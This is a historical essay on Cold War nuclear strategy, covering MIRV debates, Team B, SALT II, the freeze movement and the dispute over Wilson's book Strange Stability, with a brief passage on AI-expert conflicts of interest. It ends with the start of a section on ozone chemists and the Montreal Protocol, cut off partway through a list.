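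In *Rethinking the Unthinkable*, Gallagher (2019) doubts that the definition is still useful. She acknowledges that analysis of strategic stability sometimes produced inventive proposals and successful negotiations, but argues that it has become "more of a hindrance than a help" because it treats arms control as a technical matter and neglects political relations between governments. The history of the treaties partly supports her. START, the 1991 treaty on strategic weapons, came into force in 1994, when relations were good. In 2002 the United States left the ABM Treaty to build defences against countries such as North Korea and Iran. Russian officials objected that the system might eventually threaten their retaliatory forces, which is roughly what McNamara had tried to explain to Kosygin. The United States withdrew from the 1987 missile treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating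 it.

New START, which the two countries signed in 2010, limited each to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, and its preamble recognised the relationship between offensive and defensive weapons. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two governments used in 2021, and it expired on 5 February 2026.

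## Multiple warheads and nuclear war-fighting: disputes the shared idea did not settle, 1968–1983

The 1972 agreements limited the number of missiles but not the number of warheads on each one. By the arms controllers' reasoning, this was a dangerous gap.

Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and a warhead destroys the silo it is aimed at 80 per cent of the time. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker who fires them all, two to a silo, can target 500 silos. Both warheads fail at 4 per cent of those silos, so the attack destroys 480 missiles. The attacker then has none left and the victim has 520. Aiming one warhead at every silo destroys 800 missiles, but the attacker still has none left and the victim has 200. As long as a missile destroys less than one enemy missile on average, whoever fires first ends up with the smaller force.

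With ten warheads on each missile, the attacker needs only 200 missiles to aim two warheads at each of the 1,000 silos. It destroys 960 silos and still has 800 missiles with 8,000 warheads, while the victim has 40 missiles with 400 warheads. The victim could have done the same by firing first, and both governments would know this in a crisis. A freeze on launchers does not help, because it fixes the number of targets while the number of warheads aimed at them increases.

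The example leaves out bombers and submarines. Multiple warheads on submarines worried the theorists less, because submarines were hard to find. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) quotes McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, describing a MIRV in a silo as a "good killer, but not a good survivor".

### Why the United States deployed them

President Johnson authorised the American multiple-warhead programme in January 1965, to overcome Soviet missile defences and to add warheads cheaply. The first flight test took place on 16 August 1968. Anyone who wanted a ban had to get it soon, because each side could observe the other's flight tests but could not see how many warheads a missile in its silo carried. Once one side had finished testing, the other would have to assume that it was deploying the weapon.

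In April 1969 Senator Edward Brooke, a Massachusetts Republican, urged Nixon to propose a moratorium on tests, and 113 House members sponsored resolutions with the same aim. A House subcommittee heard fifteen witnesses that summer, including Donald Brennan and George Kistiakowsky. Its report, the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Diplomatic and Strategic Impact of Multiple Warhead Missiles* (1969), is a good record of how both sides used the idea of stability.

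John Foster, the Pentagon's research chief, told the subcommittee that a weapon was stabilising if it helped a country's forces survive an attack or get through the other side's defences, and destabilising if it could destroy the other side's forces or intercept them. By this test, he argued, American MIRVs were stabilising, because they were too small to threaten silos and would only ensure that retaliation reached its targets. MIRVs on the huge Soviet SS-9 would be destabilising. Critics replied that existing American missiles could already overwhelm the Soviet defences. They added that Pentagon officials had spoken of making the submarine-launched Poseidon missile accurate enough for "hard targets", which suggested a first-strike role.

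The subcommittee mostly sided with the critics. It concluded that MIRVs might increase the temptation to strike first and urged the administration to seek a freeze in the coming talks with Moscow. But it advised against passing the resolutions, arguing that negotiators could handle the matter better.

Gerard Smith, the new director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had already proposed that both countries add no more launchers, missile defences or MIRVs. He warned that an agreement that left some weapons unrestricted would only "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". His agency calculated that 400 SS-9s with eight warheads each could launch 3,200 warheads at the Minuteman force. Two of Kissinger's own aides came to favour Smith's proposal. Melvin Laird, the secretary of defence, accepted in June 1969 that a MIRV ban was in the American interest, but had changed his mind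 by September.

Nixon forbade Smith to put the proposal to the Soviet delegation. By Kieninger's account, Nixon and Kissinger hoped that MIRVs would restore some of the lost American superiority, and they wanted to trade progress in the talks for Soviet help over Vietnam. The Senate voted 72 to 6 for a suspension in April 1970. The administration then offered Moscow a ban but expected a refusal, because the ban required inspectors on Soviet soil. Both the American offer and the Soviet reply banned deployment, but the American offer also banned testing, while the Soviet reply banned production and allowed no inspectors. The United States had nearly finished its tests and the Soviet Union had hardly begun, so each side left out of its ban the step it still needed to take. The first American missiles with MIRVs entered service that June.

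The American lead did not last long. Kissinger told senators in June 1972 that he was confident the United States would keep its advantage in warheads for the life of the Interim Agreement, but the Soviet Union deployed its first MIRVs in 1974 and was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force. *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) quotes Kissinger's wish, at a press briefing on 3 December 1974, that he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully". Michael Krepon, an American arms-control analyst, did not believe him, and argued in a 2016 post for Arms Control Wonk that every key participant had known what would follow. David Packard, the deputy secretary of defence, at least claimed not to see it. Krepon's *Why MIRV?* quotes his 1971 testimony that a world without MIRVs would not be significantly different.

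This outcome is a problem for the view that common ground was enough. Most of the arms controllers agreed on a clear position on MIRVs, perhaps more than they ever agreed about defending silos, but they still lost. Sentinel's interceptors had needed land near suburbs and new money from Congress, which gave opponents something to block. MIRVs went into existing silos and submarines, where no residents objected, and the senators who voted for Brooke's resolution did not refuse to pay for the weapons. Many observers also expected a ban on missile defences to lead to a ban on MIRVs, so the fight over MIRVs seemed less urgent than the one over defences. Some still considered the question open later, and Potter (1977) called it a myth that the time for a verifiable ban had passed.

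### Nitze's window

Paul Nitze, who represented the Pentagon on Smith's delegation, declined Nixon's offer of a private channel for reporting anything he disliked about Smith's conduct. *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter of a biography of Nitze, explains that Nitze wanted a deal that would limit the growth of nuclear forces, while Nixon and Kissinger wanted one mainly to improve relations with Moscow. Nitze resigned in 1974 and became the most prominent critic of the negotiations.

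In "Assuring Strategic Stability in an Era of Détente", published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1976, Nitze asked what each country would have left after a first exchange, measured by the combined payload, or throw weight, of its surviving missiles. Soviet missiles were larger than American ones, so once they carried accurate MIRVs, the comparison would favour Moscow.

Nitze and his allies argued that the danger existed even if nobody wanted a general war. If Soviet missiles destroyed most of the Minuteman force and did little damage to cities, the president would still have submarines and bombers, but the submarines' warheads were not accurate enough to destroy silos and the bombers would take hours to arrive. He could destroy Soviet cities, but Moscow would then destroy American cities with the missiles it had held back. A president who foresaw this might give way in a crisis before anyone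 had fired, and Soviet leaders might take more risks in the Middle East or Africa. The critics called the years until new American missiles were ready, roughly the first half of the 1980s, a "window of vulnerability".

In the late 1970s analysts often assumed that 210 of the Soviet Union's 1,400 intercontinental missiles could soon destroy about 90 per cent of the American ones. With ten warheads each, 210 missiles could aim two at almost every one of the 1,054 American silos. To destroy 90 per cent of them, each warhead would need about a 68 per cent chance of success. The stability theorists had used the same kind of arithmetic. Nitze was now arguing that Minuteman missiles were vulnerable to a first strike, as Wohlstetter had argued about bombers. *Preponderance Lost*, an earlier chapter of the same biography, traces Nitze's lasting belief that American weakness invites aggression back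 to the attack on Pearl Harbor.

Nitze's opponents doubted that the number of surviving missiles mattered so much. American intelligence estimated in 1980 that the country's submarines and bombers could destroy more than 70 per cent of Soviet economic value without Minuteman. A Soviet leader would have to order an attack that nobody had rehearsed at full scale, then trust the president not to launch Minuteman on warning or retaliate afterwards. In April 1976 Jan Lodal, who had worked on arms control for Kissinger, answered Nitze in the same journal with "Assuring Strategic Stability: An Alternative View".

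### Team B, Pipes and Garthoff

Whether a Soviet leader might take such a gamble depended on what Soviet leaders believed. In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, let panels of outside experts, known as Team B, challenge the agency's estimates of Soviet forces. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the panel on Soviet aims, and Nitze was a member. A panel member later told WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, that the panel had found that the Soviet Union had a war-fighting strategy and was building forces to match.

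Team B could make a reasonable case against the CIA's methods. In the 1960s the agency had underestimated how many missile launchers the Soviet Union would build. Pipes's panel blamed such errors on analysts who assumed that Soviet leaders thought like Americans and so would stop building once they had enough to retaliate.

In July 1977 Pipes published his argument in *Commentary* as "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War". He held that civilian scientists and economists had devised the American theory of deterrence and assumed that everyone shared it. Soviet strategy, he argued, was the work of professional officers, who still regarded war as a means of policy. Their writings called for striking first, having more weapons than the enemy, targeting its forces, and protecting the population. That October, in a talk reported in The Harvard Crimson's *U.S. Defense*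 (1977), Pipes predicted that the Soviet Union would be ahead in almost every kind of nuclear weapon by 1981 or 1982.

If he was right, the arms controllers had made a serious mistake when they taught Soviet scientists their vocabulary and assumed that the Soviet government had accepted the idea. In a note on the literature published by the Hoover Institution, a sceptic argues that after the Glassboro summit of 1967 Moscow went to great lengths to convince Americans that it shared their terms.

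Raymond Garthoff, a diplomat and specialist on the Soviet military who had served on the American delegation to the talks, replied in two articles in *International Security* in 1978. He drew on public speeches and on the General Staff's restricted journal, which was less likely to contain propaganda for foreigners. Garthoff argued that Pipes had confused the question of how to win a nuclear war with the question of whether to start one. In his view, Soviet officers wrote about winning because preparing for war was their job, as it was for American officers. Political leaders would decide whether to start a war, and by the late 1960s they had accepted that neither side could attack without being destroyed. Time's *Soviet nuclear strategy has aroused U.S. suspicions* quotes Leonid Brezhnev calling nuclear war "madness" and "unwinnable", though a sceptic could dismiss anything he said in public.

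Ermarth (1978), in *Contrasts in American and Soviet Strategic Thought*, took a position between Pipes and Garthoff. He thought Soviet planners wanted to be able to survive a nuclear war and defeat the main enemy, but that they also believed striving for this ability would help prevent the war. On this reading, Pipes could be right about the manuals and Garthoff about the intentions, and the policy argument would remain open.

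### What the Soviet records showed

American officials could not check most of these claims during the Cold War, but part of the dispute concerned measurable facts. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) uses the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry from 1974 to 1990. The papers record test results, silo strengths and deployment plans.

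Engineers describe a missile's accuracy by the radius of the circle in which half its warheads land. American intelligence first put this radius at about 470 metres for the Soviet MIRVs deployed from 1974. Team B objected that this understated Soviet accuracy, and later estimates used about 400 metres. The Soviet figures in Kataev's papers are 650 to 700 metres. For the improved missiles of the end of the decade, American analysts assumed 220 to 280 metres, while the Soviet figure was 350 to 430.

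These differences matter more than they may appear to, because the chance of destroying a silo falls steeply as the radius grows. The table extends the example at the start of this section. It assumes that a warhead with a radius of 250 metres has an 80 per cent chance of destroying a silo, that the warhead's power and the silo's strength stay the same, and that the attacker sends two warheads to each of 1,000 silos.

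| Half of warheads land within | Roughly matches | Chance that one warhead destroys its silo | Silos destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 m | American estimate for the improved missiles | 80% | 960 |
| 400 m | Soviet tests of the improved missiles | 47% | 716 |
| 700 m | Soviet figure for the first MIRVs | 19% | 337 |

Using actual yields and missile numbers, Podvig calculated that the Soviet force in 1991 barely had the silo-destroying ability that American intelligence had credited it with a decade earlier. The test flights covered about 6,300 kilometres, less than the distance to the American silos, so they do not show how accurate the missiles were at full range.

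American analysts also overestimated what the Soviet Union could save from an American attack, so by Nitze's own measure the Soviet position was much weaker than he thought. They believed Soviet silos could withstand 5,000 pounds per square inch or more. None could withstand more than 1,500, and about 40 per cent could withstand no more than 150. In 1978 American intelligence expected about 650 Soviet missiles to survive a first strike, but Podvig puts the number at about 300 in 1979.

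Podvig also found that from the late 1960s to the early 1970s Soviet officials and designers fought what participants called a "small civil war" over whether to keep their vulnerable missiles, which were useful only for striking first, or build a force that could survive an attack and retaliate. They chose MIRVs in stronger silos, largely to have more warheads left for retaliation. Foster had given Congress much the same reason for American MIRVs. Both governments saw their own multiple warheads as weapons for retaliation, but many experts on each side saw the other's as preparation for a first strike.

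Part of the Team B view passes this test. The Soviet build-up was large, and Podvig does not call it benign, though he attributes it mainly to the momentum of the arms industry and the lack of anyone able to restrain it. Soviet officers later admitted that they had wanted superiority where they could get it, which supports Pipes's view of military attitudes. But the claim that mattered most for American policy, that Moscow would soon be able to destroy the Minuteman force and exploit that ability, was false.

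### SALT II

The estimates influenced politics long before anyone could check them. President Carter and Brezhnev signed the second strategic arms limitation treaty, SALT II, in Vienna on 18 June 1979. It limited each side to 2,250 missile launchers and bombers by the end of 1981. No more than 820 land-based missiles on each side could carry MIRVs, and none could carry more than ten warheads.

Critics pointed out that the treaty let the Soviet Union keep 308 launchers for its heaviest missiles, a class the United States did not have. With ten warheads on each of these missiles, the Soviet Union could aim almost three at every American silo. Supporters replied that the same missiles were big enough to carry twenty or thirty warheads each, and that only the treaty would limit them to ten.

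Both arguments applied to Carter's plan for a new missile, the MX. He intended to hide 200 of them by moving them among 4,600 shelters. An attacker would need 4,600 warheads to hit every shelter once, and if 80 per cent succeeded it would destroy 160 missiles carrying 1,600 warheads. That exchange would be unfavourable to the attacker only as long as something limited the supply of Soviet warheads. So the plan, which was supposed to reassure the treaty's critics, partly depended on the treaty. Each MX would also carry ten accurate warheads, which would make Soviet silos less safe.

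Nitze testified against ratification, and the Committee on the Present Danger, a lobby he had helped found in 1976, campaigned against it. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty by only nine votes to six in November 1979. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty aside, and the full Senate never voted on it. Both countries still broadly kept to its limits until the United States exceeded them in 1986.

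### Stability as a reason to plan for victory

In July 1980 Carter signed Presidential Directive 59, which told planners to prepare for a long nuclear war and put more emphasis on Soviet forces and leaders as targets. The Team B member who spoke to WGBH called this a vindication. That probably gives the panel too much credit, since the Pentagon had been working on limited nuclear options since 1974.

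Colin Gray, a British-born strategist at the Hudson Institute, published "Strategic Stability Reconsidered" in *Daedalus* in the autumn of 1980, twenty years after Brennan's special issue on arms control in the same journal. He accepted stability as a goal but argued that the arms controllers had defined it wrongly, because they had treated the vulnerability of both populations as a source of safety.

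Gray began with America's promise to its allies to use nuclear weapons first, if necessary, to stop a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. He argued that a president who expected to lose his whole country in return could not make that promise believable. Gray thought Soviet leaders feared defeat and the loss of their control over the state more than they feared casualties, so the most stable balance was one in which they expected to lose any war. This required weapons that could destroy Soviet forces and command posts, and defences that would keep American losses bearable. In another article that year, Gray and Keith Payne suggested that such measures might hold American deaths to about 20 million. Gray returned to the differences between American and Soviet ways of thinking about war in *Nuclear Strategy and National Style* (1981), a study for the Defense Nuclear Agency.

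Harvard International Review's *Implications of Soviet Strategy* made a related case for superiority. It argued that a country that would win the largest war can threaten to escalate any smaller one, so its opponent will back down early. Arms controllers replied to both arguments that a force able to keep American losses bearable would have to destroy most Soviet missiles before they launched, and that Soviet leaders who believed it could do so would have a strong reason to fire first in a crisis. Gray's policy might deter a Soviet leader from a planned invasion but provoke one who was frightened by a radar warning.

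Experts could now defend opposite policies by appealing to stability. Gallagher distinguishes the logic of the Cambridge community, the 1960s circle of scholars around Harvard and MIT, from that of the Reagan administration, although both described arms control as a means to strategic stability. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) makes a similar point about the talks that produced the 1991 treaty, in which each government used its own version of stability to justify its proposals.

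A shared word like "stability" is still useful if the people who use it accept a test they might fail. In Schelling's version, Americans had to ask whether an American weapon would make Soviet leaders afraid of losing theirs. Foster accepted the question in 1969 and gave a self-serving answer, which his critics could challenge by pointing to Poseidon's accuracy. Nitze also accepted it, at least in part, and because he still argued about which forces would survive, he could return to negotiating for Reagan in 1981. Gray dropped the requirement that the other side's forces be safe. After that, the word meant little more than that the speaker wanted to prevent war, a goal nobody disputed.

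### The freeze

The arms controllers also faced opposition from people who thought they had conceded too much. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher who had studied at MIT, wrote a "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race". It asked both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with new missiles and aircraft designed to carry them. The proposal was simple enough to put to voters, and in November 1982 they backed a freeze in eight of the nine states that held a referendum on one. In May 1983 the House passed a weakened freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149, but the Senate set it aside that autumn.

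Some arms controllers joined the freeze campaign, including Paul Warnke, who had been Carter's chief negotiator, but others kept their distance. Many in the movement thought the experts had spent twenty years managing an arms race they should have stopped, while many experts thought a complete freeze would be hard to verify and would block useful changes along with harmful ones.

The theory of stability supported both sides. A ban on flight tests would have stopped the MX and kept missiles from becoming more accurate, and the table above shows how much depended on accuracy. But a freeze would also have kept all the ten-warhead missiles that both countries already had, and prevented either from replacing them with single-warhead missiles that were less tempting to attack. Which effect mattered more depended on whether one expected governments to use their freedom to build safer or more dangerous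 weapons, and the record since 1969 favoured the movement's pessimism.

In April 1983 a commission that Reagan had appointed under Brent Scowcroft, a retired general, tried to satisfy both Congress and the Pentagon. It reported that a disarming Soviet attack was virtually impossible, largely because the Soviet Union could not strike the silos and the bomber bases at the same moment. Opponents of Safeguard had said much the same in 1969. The commission then recommended putting 100 MX missiles into existing Minuteman silos, although these had supposedly become too vulnerable to use, and developing a small missile with a single warhead for later. Congress paid for 50 of the MX missiles, and the small missile never entered service. Smith had wanted to stop multiple warheads before anyone deployed them. In January 1993 the American and Russian presidents signed a treaty banning them on land-based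 missiles, but it never came into force.

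## Whether the arms controllers were independent of the weapons establishment

The arms controllers are usually portrayed as scientists who knew the weapons from the inside and tried to restrain the governments that built them. Much of this portrait comes from their colleagues. Garwin and von Hippel's *In Memoriam* remembered Hans Bethe as a "citizen-advocate seeking to stem the arms race". Garwin and Gottfried's *Hans in War and Peace* (2005) described his path from designing nuclear bombs to warning presidents about them. After Garwin died, Peace Magazine's *Richard L. Garwin, 1928-2025* praised him for telling officials what a technology would cost as well as how to develop it.

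In *Strange stability* (2025), Benjamin Wilson, a historian of science at Harvard, argues that the arms controllers belonged to the weapons establishment, concealed their conflicts of interest, and used a reputation for objectivity to keep disarmament out of serious debate. If he is right, the agreement among them that Adler attributes to shared ideas may be due as much to their having the same employers.

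### Protection first, theory afterwards

One of Wilson's main claims in the Harvard Gazette interview *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren't peacemakers we thought they were* is that American strategists argued for protecting retaliatory weapons before they talked about strategic stability, so they cannot have derived the policy from the theory. The dates support him, since Wohlstetter's group finished its study of bomber bases four years before Schelling circulated his paper on surprise attack.

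He also argues that strategists borrowed their vocabulary, including "deterrence," which lawyers brought into nuclear policy from criminology. According to Wilson, Senator Brien McMahon, who had run the Justice Department's criminal division, introduced the word to the nuclear debate in September 1951 while asking for thousands of atomic weapons. Two years later Gordon Dean, another lawyer from the department, used it to argue that hundreds of thousands of bombs would deter little better than a few thousand.

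"Stability" was just as adaptable. According to CISAC's *Disarmament, Arms Control, and Stability*, the summary of a talk Wilson gave at Stanford, most strategists meant a static balance. Jerome Wiesner, who had trained as a control engineer, meant something closer to a thermostat, a comprehensive system of arms control that would detect changes in the arms race and correct them over many years. A static balance is possible even with very large arsenals, but Wiesner's system would have kept up pressure to limit their size.

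Wilson accused strategists of distorting the concept to suit policies they already preferred. John Foster's defence of American MIRVs and Colin Gray's case for planning to win a nuclear war both fit that accusation.

But the theory was more than a justification for what the armed services already wanted. The Air Force wanted its own bombers safe without any theory, but it had no obvious reason to want Soviet missiles safe or to leave American cities undefended. Schelling argued for both, and a theory invented to suit the Pentagon would hardly have included those conclusions.

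### Consultants and disarmers

Wilson calls the scientists who advised the government "R&D elites", because they also worked for the institutions that developed its weapons, including private contractors. Their work could bring scientific rewards as well as fees. Wilson's doctoral dissertation, *Insiders and outsiders* (2014), describes consultants who studied in secret whether lasers could destroy ballistic missiles. Their calculations and experiments founded nonlinear optics, the physics of light so intense that it changes how a material responds to it.

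He told the Harvard Gazette that these advisers always argued for more research and development to make better weapons. They might oppose deploying a system but still want to study it. *Stopping Sentinel*, an account of the campaign against the Sentinel missile defence, shows why this position could be less cautious than it sounds. Engineers had designed the short-range Sprint interceptor for Nike-X, a large defence of cities that the United States never deployed, so Sprint was available when Johnson wanted a smaller system in 1967. A Seattle critic named Mack then wrote to Bethe that the planned base was five miles from the city centre, and that the "thin" defence was beginning to look like a destabilising thick one.

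Wilson says the same advisers spent a great deal of effort arguing that disarmament was utopian. They reasoned that nobody could verify it or erase the knowledge of how to make a bomb, so the first country to rearm would have a big advantage. Wilson points out that this conclusion was convenient for laboratories that made weapons.

The argument that disarmament would be unstable may still be correct, depending on how quickly inspectors could detect cheating. Suppose, with invented figures, that two disarmed countries could each build a first bomb one year after deciding to, and five more every month after that. If one starts secretly and the other notices after three months, the cheater will have about fifteen bombs before its rival has any. If inspectors notice within a week, the lead is one or two. Someone who believed the argument and wanted disarmament would therefore have put money into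 inspection. In *The Abolition* (1984), the writer Jonathan Schell went further and argued that each side's ability to rearm would itself deter cheating. Schelling was still unconvinced in 2009, when he wrote that in a world without nuclear weapons every crisis would be a nuclear crisis.

### The *Scientific American* article

Wilson's most disputed evidence concerns "Anti-Ballistic-Missile Systems", which Bethe and Garwin published in *Scientific American* in March 1968. Few critics of Sentinel had better credentials, since Bethe had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos during the Second World War and Garwin had worked out the design of the first hydrogen device.

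Bethe and Garwin explained how an attacker could defeat a missile defence by fairly simple means. Besides decoys, a missile could release clouds of thin wires, cut to half the wavelength of the defender's radar so that a little metal would return a strong echo. The attacker could hide a warhead anywhere in the cloud. The attacker could also explode a warhead high in the atmosphere, stripping electrons from the air, which would absorb or bend the radar beams for some minutes while other warheads came in behind. They added that a light system would create demand for a heavy one.

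The article became a model for later scientists who wanted to criticise weapons in public. But Wilson found that Bethe and Garwin had first submitted a draft in favour of the system. *Strange Stability*, Matias's essay about the book, quotes Wilson's description of the "assertive hand-holding" by which the magazine's editors turned them into opponents. Wilson repeated the charge in a January 2026 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, arguing that the two physicists had served the missile defence they publicly criticised.

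The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* page *Hans Bethe* lists four replies to Wilson's article, all hostile. Garwin's son Tom called the article a "false and incoherent vilification". Frank von Hippel defended Bethe's and Garwin's integrity, and the security scholar Herbert Lin wrote under the heading "Facts and physics still matter". The historian Barton Bernstein went through the documents, and his *Responsibility in scholarship* (2026) disputes several of the readings Wilson uses to show that Bethe, Garwin and their fellow advisers had supported work on missile defence.

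| Document | Wilson's use of it | Bernstein's objection |
|---|---|---|
| White House science advisers on the Army's Nike-Zeus system, 1960 | They saw "valid arguments" | They wrote only that there "may be" valid arguments |
| Bethe's letter of October 1960 | He recommended $335 million for missile defence | The letter is ambiguous, and he may have endorsed a $63 million cut |
| Advisory panel's report, October 1965 | The panel wanted to continue designing and evaluating a system | Wilson left out its early warning that deployment might be a net disadvantage to the country |
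| Garwin's letter to every senator, July 1969 | A brief mention | Garwin openly told them that he had contributed to the concepts behind Safeguard |

The omission from the 1965 report is the most serious of these because the missing sentence changes how a reader would understand the rest. Bernstein suggests that the panel had compromised, giving supporters of missile defence some research money instead of the deployment they wanted. Wilson could accept that and still say that the advisers had always recommended research. The two men disagree more about whether such advice counts as restraint than about what the panel advised.

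Bernstein objects mainly to the motive Wilson attributes to the physicists who wrote the 1968 article. Wilson conceded that it was hard to say why they accepted the editors' changes, but wrote that they "seem to have calculated" that they could oppose the Pentagon in public and remain insiders. Bernstein sees no evidence of a calculation. He also thinks the published text left room for a light defence. The magazine announced that the physicists had shown how to "nullify" any system so far proposed, but the article described ways to "reduce" a system's effectiveness. In 1980 the physicist Jeremy Bernstein, who is no relation, read the article as allowing that a defence might work at a single point such as a missile site.

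A friendly first draft would also have been less scandalous in late 1967 than it looks now. In Moscow that December, Wiesner, Jack Ruina and their colleagues were still telling Soviet scientists that a thin defence might be tolerable, so an arms controller could honestly have started out for or against one. Other historians cannot easily establish what the draft contained, because the government has closed Bethe's papers to researchers on national security grounds. Bernstein has asked Wilson and the magazine to put their copies online.

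### Deception or self-deception

Both sides agree that Bethe and Garwin did secret defence work while criticising defence policy, and Garwin's letter shows that he told senators so. They disagree about money and candour. Matias wrote that both men were "cashing in on contracts with weapons makers". Bernstein doubts that Garwin, whose regular employer was IBM, consulted for any outside defence contractor after 1952, and if he is right, the accusation is unfair to Garwin. Bernstein doesn't deny that Bethe had financial ties to contractors, but he objects to the assumption that they decided Bethe's views.

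Reviewers describe the book's charge differently. Publishers Weekly's review of *Strange Stability* (2025) praised Wilson for showing that the scientists had a financial incentive to escalate the arms race, and repeated his story of one who told a student protester in 1974 that finding ways to kill people was not "necessarily bad for society". Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, called the book's story one of "collaboration and self-deception" in an endorsement that the bookseller Abbey's reprints. Wilson told the Harvard Gazette that the scientists ended up serving forces they claimed to control, "sometimes without realizing they were doing it".

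The milder version is easier to defend because it requires only that everyone who invited, cleared or paid Bethe during his career assumed that weapons research would continue, not that he made any secret calculation. It is also closer to Wilson's dissertation, in which the experts were both insiders and outsiders who rallied with residents against missile sites while using their connections at the White House.

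### What a financial interest can show

A reader can check some of the arms controllers' claims, such as that wires reflect radar, without knowing who paid the physicists who made them. The general case against missile defence has also held up. According to War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, the United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defences over about seventy years. None has yet demonstrated that it could intercept even one warhead under the conditions of a real nuclear attack.

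Ralph Lapp, who had worked on the wartime bomb project and advised the Pentagon, also attacked Sentinel, even though he had cut his ties with all government projects and no longer had a stake in them. According to Time, he told a Seattle audience that Johnson's decision was political and that the system could harm the people it was meant to protect. His agreement is good evidence that opposition to Sentinel didn't depend on insiders' motives. It doesn't help settle the same question about disarmament, because he too wanted the country to rely on its existing deterrent.

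Experts' interests matter more when nobody can check their answers, as was true of much of nuclear strategy. Commander Michael Axel makes a related point in his review of the book for the U.S. Naval Institute. As Matias summarises it, scientists had unusual influence over nuclear policy because policymakers cannot learn much from weapons they rarely use, and so depend on experts' forecasts. It is therefore fair to ask who pays a forecaster, although the answer cannot show that the forecast is wrong. Funding may also affect which forecasts people make. The government paid many people to calculate how a small arsenal would fare in a surprise attack, and far fewer to work out how inspectors might police a world without nuclear weapons.

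### Whether they stopped anything

The scientists' opposition helped set the weapons establishment back considerably on missile defence, which suggests that it was more than the performance that one of Wilson's chapter titles calls it. Outside scientists helped to stop Safeguard from growing, and the treaty of 1972 ruled out a national defence for thirty years. In 1991 Bethe and Garwin were still warning the leaders of two congressional committees, by letter, against legislation that might weaken the treaty. Garwin also campaigned against a supersonic airliner that Nixon supported. Nixon abolished the President's Science Advisory Committee in 1973, which he probably wouldn't have done if his advisers had only lent him respectability.

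Wilson reasonably answers that limits on deployment left research budgets alone. Matias quotes the book's phrase for this, the "doctrine of development without deployment". The treaty on missile defence partly fits it, since both countries could keep testing fixed, land-based interceptors.

Arms controllers several times backed measures that would have stopped weapons development, which suggests some independence from the weapons establishment. In 1964, Jerome Wiesner and Herbert York argued for a complete ban on nuclear tests. In 1969, many of their colleagues wanted to halt flight tests of MIRVs, missiles carrying several independently targeted warheads. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty prohibited developing or testing any missile defence except fixed, land-based systems. But those who wanted to stop development mostly lost, and the one test ban they got, in 1963, still allowed underground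 tests. Kennedy won the military's support for it by promising vigorous underground testing and well-funded laboratories, and the United States conducted more tests after the treaty than before.

The advisers' discretion also let the public believe that the experts approved of government policy. In *Advice and Dissent* (1974), the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel asked whether government scientists were advising the government or legitimising it. The book's chapter on Sentinel and Safeguard argues that officials publicly misrepresented the confidential advice they had received. Von Hippel is now one of Wilson's critics, but the book made part of Wilson's case.

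In Adler's account, rival theories compete and the government then selects one. The Pentagon's funding undermines this as an explanation of why disarmament lost. The Pentagon paid for much of the competition, including most of RAND's work, and paid almost nobody to develop plans for abolition, so disarmament started with a handicap that had little to do with its merits. Money explains much less well why the arms controllers also beat the war-fighting school and the supporters of missile defence in 1972. The war-fighting school had the same sponsors and could promise them more weapons, and contractors would have earned more from a full missile defence than from a treaty against one. Adler's account holds up here, because ideas and domestic politics are still needed to explain the result.

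### Reading the book in 2026

J. Nathan Matias, a technology policy researcher who leads a group studying the social effects of digital technology, read *Strange Stability* as a guide to arguments about AI. He compared the physicists' warnings of 1968 with scientists' current warnings of catastrophe. His parallels include technologists who say that only more research on dangerous systems can protect society, scientists who keep their investments and consulting for technology companies secret, and a public movement against polluting facilities near homes.

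He thinks the words "safety" and "alignment" may work the way "stability" did. If people in the industry can define such words, he argues, they can steer public debate and government policy to their advantage. He also suspects that well-funded scientists who predict disaster from future AI want something like the military-industrial complex and the job security that came with it. Wilson, more tentatively, told the Harvard Gazette he had a hunch that the traditional military complex still mattered, and suspected that Silicon Valley now supplied some of the most influential R&D elites. He added that present arrangements might only be understood by a future historian, because the ones he studied had been hidden from the public.

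Wilson supported his claims about the 1960s with letters, drafts and contracts. Matias offers no such evidence about any AI researcher, and he introduces his remark about job security with "I wonder", so his essay does not establish a hidden conflict of interest in AI. It gives good reasons to look for one, though, since some AI experts define what "safe" means while working for the companies whose systems they judge. Publishing the tests in advance would help outsiders see whether a company's own product ever failed them.

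The parallel is weakest for AI systems already in use, which outsiders can examine as nobody could examine a nuclear war. Matias himself relies on this difference when he calls for independent evaluation of deployed systems. He admits that his argument is also financial, because he wants governments, universities and auditing firms to provide stable, middle-class jobs for the evaluators.

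## Ozone chemists and the Montreal Protocol, 1974–1990

Unlike the nuclear strategists, the scientists who warned about the ozone layer could test their theory by measurement, but the decisive measurements took thirteen years. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited the chemicals responsible, two weeks before the first of those results came out, so the usual account, in which scientists agreed and governments then acted, gets the order slightly wrong.

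### How chlorine destroys ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of the usual two. It makes up less than one part per million of the atmosphere, and most of it is in the stratosphere, more than six miles up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that damages DNA and can cause skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon that industry began using in the 1930s. They don't burn, corrode metal or poison people, and by the 1970s manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, plastic foam and spray cans.

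The same stability allows CFCs to reach the ozone layer, where they do their damage in four steps:

1. CFCs escape into the air and slowly drift up to the stratosphere, because nothing lower down breaks them apart or washes them out in rain.
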